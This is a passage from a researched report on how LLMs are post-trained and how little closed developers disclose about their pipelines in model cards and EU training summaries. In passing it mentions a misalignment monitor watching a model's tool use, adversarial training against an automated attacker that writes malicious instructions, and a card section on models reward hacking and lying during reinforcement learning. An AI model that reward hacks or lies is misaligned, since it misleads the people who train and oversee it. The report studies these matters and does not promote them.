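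Anthropic did something similar when it collected data for its early assistant, as Bai and colleagues reported. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of Claude 4 describes a more recent case. For one set of results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the model made several attempts at each problem. Anthropic discarded those that broke existing tests, and an internal scoring model picked the best of the rest. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic used this procedure for a benchmark, so it is not evidence that the ordinary product worked this way.

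Some products make several attempts at a request at once. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, mentions "parallel test-time compute", but does not explain how the system combines the attempts or chooses between them. The system could use a reward model, but it could also use a vote or the main model itself.

Best-of-*n* is poorly suited to everyday requests because sixteen answers take about sixteen times as much computation as one, and the user cannot start reading until the system has chosen an answer. Rejection sampling can build much of the benefit into the weights during training, so the developer does most of the extra computation only once. Best-of-*n* makes more sense for difficult, valuable tasks, especially when a test program can remove the bad attempts first.

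The components used in training and on live requests therefore overlap, but only partly:

| Component | Used in training | Used on a live request |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, later the deployed model | Yes | Yes, it writes the answer |
| Reference model | In many recipes | No |
| Value model | Usually with PPO | No |
| Scalar reward model | In many recipes | Only if the system scores answers, as in best-of-*n* |
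| Specialist teachers | In some recipes | No |
| Programs that check answers | For verifiable rewards | Sometimes, to filter attempts or as a tool |
| Software for the system prompt and conversation | Often, to format the examples | Yes |
| Router | Has its own training | In some products |
| Safety probes and classifiers | Have their own training | Yes, in products such as Fable |
| Fallback model | Has its own training | Only after a classifier flags the request |
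| Tools and the software that runs them | For agentic tasks | When the model calls them |
| Misalignment monitor | Can check the model's actions | Yes, when Astra uses tools |
| Draft module | In some recipes, alongside the main model | Optional, to speed up generation |

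## How much do developers disclose about their pipelines?

Some developers publish nearly everything another laboratory would need to repeat their training. Others release the finished weights with a report on how they made them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights of their main models private, describe post-training in a few sentences.

### What each kind of source can establish

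| Kind of source | Example | What a reader can check | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open release | Olmo 3 | The stages, using the data, code and checkpoints | Very little |
| Technical report with open weights | DeepSeek-V4 | The architecture, and how the base and final weights differ | The order of stages, the rewards and the teachers |
| Card for a closed model | GPT-6 Astra | How the product behaves | Everything about training |
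| Training summary under EU law | GPT-6 Astra | Almost nothing directly | The types and sources of data |
| Statement by an outside expert | Lambert on recent GPT models | Whether it fits other evidence | The statement itself |
| Anonymous leak | Claims about the size of GPT-6 | Usually nothing before release | Everything |

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's training data, code and checkpoints from intermediate stages. Anyone can download the checkpoints from before and after DPO and compare them to check that it came between SFT and reinforcement learning. Repeating the whole run would be expensive, but repeating one stage on a smaller scale is realistic.

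With an open-weight release, readers can count the weights and test the finished model, but developers seldom release the reward data or the specialist teachers. We know that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten specialists only because DeepSeek described how it trained them. Other researchers can test the same method on small models, as *Open-MOPD* did, but those tests can't show whether a particular company used it.

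A closed developer's card is good evidence for the claims it contains, because the company knows its own recipe and published the card under its own name. But the text can change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and one revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

### Two accounts of DeepSeek-V4

If a short document doesn't mention a training method, that is only weak evidence that the company didn't use it. DeepSeek's full report on V4 describes specialist models, rubrics, a policy that judges its own answers, and on-policy distillation. A separate public document, *DeepSeek V4 Technical Documentation* (DeepSeek, 2026), covers post-training in one paragraph. There, DeepSeek says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs by hand or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on user input.

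Someone who read only the short document would probably conclude that DeepSeek used SFT alone, because the paragraph doesn't mention reinforcement learning, rewards or teachers. The cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are about as brief on this subject, and there are no full public reports on their models to compare them with.

### What the closed developers' training sections say

The data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra card has three short paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI says it trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it says its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. They learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes, which also helps them follow safety policies. The third is a note about the test scores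 of older models.

The second paragraph matches the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, so it describes a family of models and reveals nothing specific to Astra. The older card also listed the public internet, third parties, users, and human trainers and researchers as sources of the data. OpenAI left that sentence out of the Astra card's training section.

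Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that it changed how it graded answers during reinforcement learning to improve alignment, and that it built protections for users under 18 into post-training. It also trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions. These passages do not show where each step came in the training sequence.

Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Most of the training section covers how Anthropic cleaned the data and how its web crawler behaves. Anthropic gives post-training one sentence, stating that the model underwent "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026)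 had called the same work "substantial". According to Mowshowitz, the training section for Fable 5.2, the newest version, does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

The next section of the Fable 5.1 card is more informative, stating that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic therefore still collects human comparisons, but it could use them to train a scalar reward model, calibrate a language model judge or supply pairs for DPO. A later section covers reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments, so reinforcement learning was clearly part of the process. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about the June models, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

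Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, describes pretraining and post-training data separately. According to the card, the post-training data included "different types of instruction tuning data", reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, and Google trained the model with reinforcement learning. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to the earlier card.

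Google (2026) used the same sentence about post-training data in a July 2026 summary for EU law and again for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download. Open weights therefore do not guarantee a fuller account of training. Google has published newer cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows how much a developer can report. In the table, a dash means that the passages on training data and process give no information:

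| Detail | InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of post-training stages | SFT, reward model, PPO | – | – | – |
| Reward models | One, with 6 billion weights | – | – | – |
| Human preferences | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | – | Used, amount not given | Used, amount not given |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO on 256,000 rollouts | Used, no details | – | Used, no details |
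| Share of data from people | Can be worked out | – | – | – |
| Merging of specialists | Not part of the recipe | – | – | – |

OpenAI has revealed more about its rewards when something went wrong. Its posts on sycophancy and goblins are more useful for understanding reward models than the Astra card's training section.

### What EU law makes public

The EU AI Act requires more disclosure, but mainly about data. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

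The public summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary is meant to make the data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The template therefore covers where the data came from, but includes very little about how the developer used them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

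The technical documentation covers much more of the pipeline. Annex XI of the Act requires it to describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimize. A full description would presumably cover the stages and the rewards. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request but do not have to publish it. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there to hold copies and deal with the authorities, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

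### What the EU summary adds for Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains more about data than the training section of the card. It lists the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the template's highest category. Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens would fall into the same category, so the figure doesn't help much in comparing large models.

Several entries probably concern post-training, at least in part:

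- OpenAI may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs.
- OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks. Experienced professionals, for example, produced data that represent real office work.
- GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data.
- "Specialized internal and third-party models" generated more, for purposes that may include instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety.

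The summary gives no amounts for these sources, so readers cannot calculate the share that came from people. It also does not specify which data were used as SFT examples, preference pairs or prompts for reinforcement learning. A user's conversation could have been used in any of these ways, or in pretraining.

OpenAI's web crawl ended in about May 2026, but the newest training data date from August 6, four weeks before the model's release. OpenAI may well have used data collected that late in post-training, though it does not say so.

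Astra's summary is at least easy to find. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab scored the 80 public summaries they found for transparency and usefulness. They report that summaries were hard to access and often vague or incomplete. Blankvoort and colleagues consider missing summaries the most prominent problem. They advise providers to follow the template closely and to mention the summary on the model's own pages, such as the introductory file of a code repository.

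The duty to publish a summary became enforceable on August 2, 2026, and providers that don't comply risk fines. The AI Office is investigating, according to a Euractiv report that the Lab cites. Even if a provider complied fully, the public would not learn how many reward models it used, because that information belongs in the confidential documentation, if anywhere.

### Does OpenAI distill from several specialists?

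In a slide from *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (November 20, 2026), Lambert credited MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing on-policy distillation from several specialist models. Lambert said that DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and others also use it, "e.g. latest GPT models". The slide gives no source for the claim about GPT models and does not specify which ones it means.

The claim deserves some weight because Lambert has worked on open post-training recipes since 2023 and follows the field closely, and because it fits the wider trend in published recipes. But Lambert works at Trillium Labs, not OpenAI, and the evidence is weaker than for the other models on the slide, whose developers have described their training. For now, the claim is best attributed to Lambert.

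In its EU summary, OpenAI mentions specialized internal models that generated training examples. This does not confirm that the models served as teachers in on-policy distillation, since such teachers do not need to generate examples. They could be teachers, but the summary would fit equally well if they were tools for producing data in rare languages.

Outsiders cannot settle the question by examining the weights. Shen and colleagues found that distillation changed more weights than GRPO did, but they could compare the models from before and after each stage. OpenAI does not publish Astra's weights from before or after any stage.

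### Rumors about architecture

Claims about unreleased models are much less reliable. Before GPT-6 came out, BestHub's *What’s Inside GPT‑6’s ‘Spud’ Release?* put it at 5 to 6 trillion parameters, with a context window of 2 million tokens. Other figures circulated around the launch, and AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* traced claims of 10 trillion parameters and 1.5 million tokens to accounts on X that post leaks.

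OpenAI documents a context length of roughly 1.05 million tokens, according to AI2SQL, so both rumors were wrong about it. The training section of the Astra card gives no parameter count. The two rumored counts differ by nearly a factor of two, and neither has official support.

AI2SQL also mentions unverified reports that one model supervised another's training. This sounds a little like distillation, but "supervised" could also mean grading answers or watching for failed runs. These reports should not count as independent support for Lambert's statement.

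### What a transparency index can measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, asks companies the same questions so that readers can compare their disclosures. One question in the December 2025 edition covers how a developer acquires data, with seven categories: existing public datasets, web crawling, the company's own products, licensing, human creation or annotation, generation by models, and other methods. Google's report lists crawling and licensing from third parties among its methods.

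The instructions use RLHF as an example. If people compare answers that a model wrote, the developer should select both human annotation and generation by models. If the developer instead uses a ready-made preference dataset, it should select existing public data.

A company can therefore answer this question correctly without revealing whether it uses RLHF. Two developers might both select human annotation and model generation, one because people rank its model's answers, and the other because people write examples for SFT and a model writes text for pretraining. Such questions are useful for comparing openness about data, but readers can learn little from the answers about how the stages fit together.

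### Why developers withhold details

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data construction and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Both reasons could apply to post-training today, when a good recipe can be worth as much as a larger model.

Regulators accept part of the argument about competition. According to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, the Commission considered trade secrets and confidential business information when it designed the public summary. Copyright is another likely motive for secrecy, though companies have less reason to say so. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* notes that developers have grown more reluctant to disclose their training data, while rightsholders want to know whether their works are in it.

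Anthropic worries about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, so Fable 5's classifiers target requests about topics such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic doesn't give this concern as a reason for its short training section, but the same concern would apply to publishing a detailed recipe.

Critics reply that secrecy makes a company's claims impossible to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination (test questions that end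 up in the training data), but it had stopped publishing some details. These criticisms are more about testing than training, and outsiders can check even less about training.

The case for secrecy is strongest for details a rival could copy directly, such as data mixtures, rubric text and training settings. It is weaker for basic facts, such as whether a company trains a separate reward model. Knowing that reinforcement learning comes after SFT, for example, would help a rival very little. Microsoft, Xiaomi and DeepSeek publish such facts and still compete, although developers with fewer users may gain more from the attention that openness brings.

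Confidential documentation protects trade secrets while letting authorities examine the process, but researchers cannot read it or build on it. Lambert says the open literature on post-training has "a lot of empty space" around ideas that will matter in five or more years, and that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for most groups. This expense makes it harder for outside researchers to fill the gaps with their own experiments.
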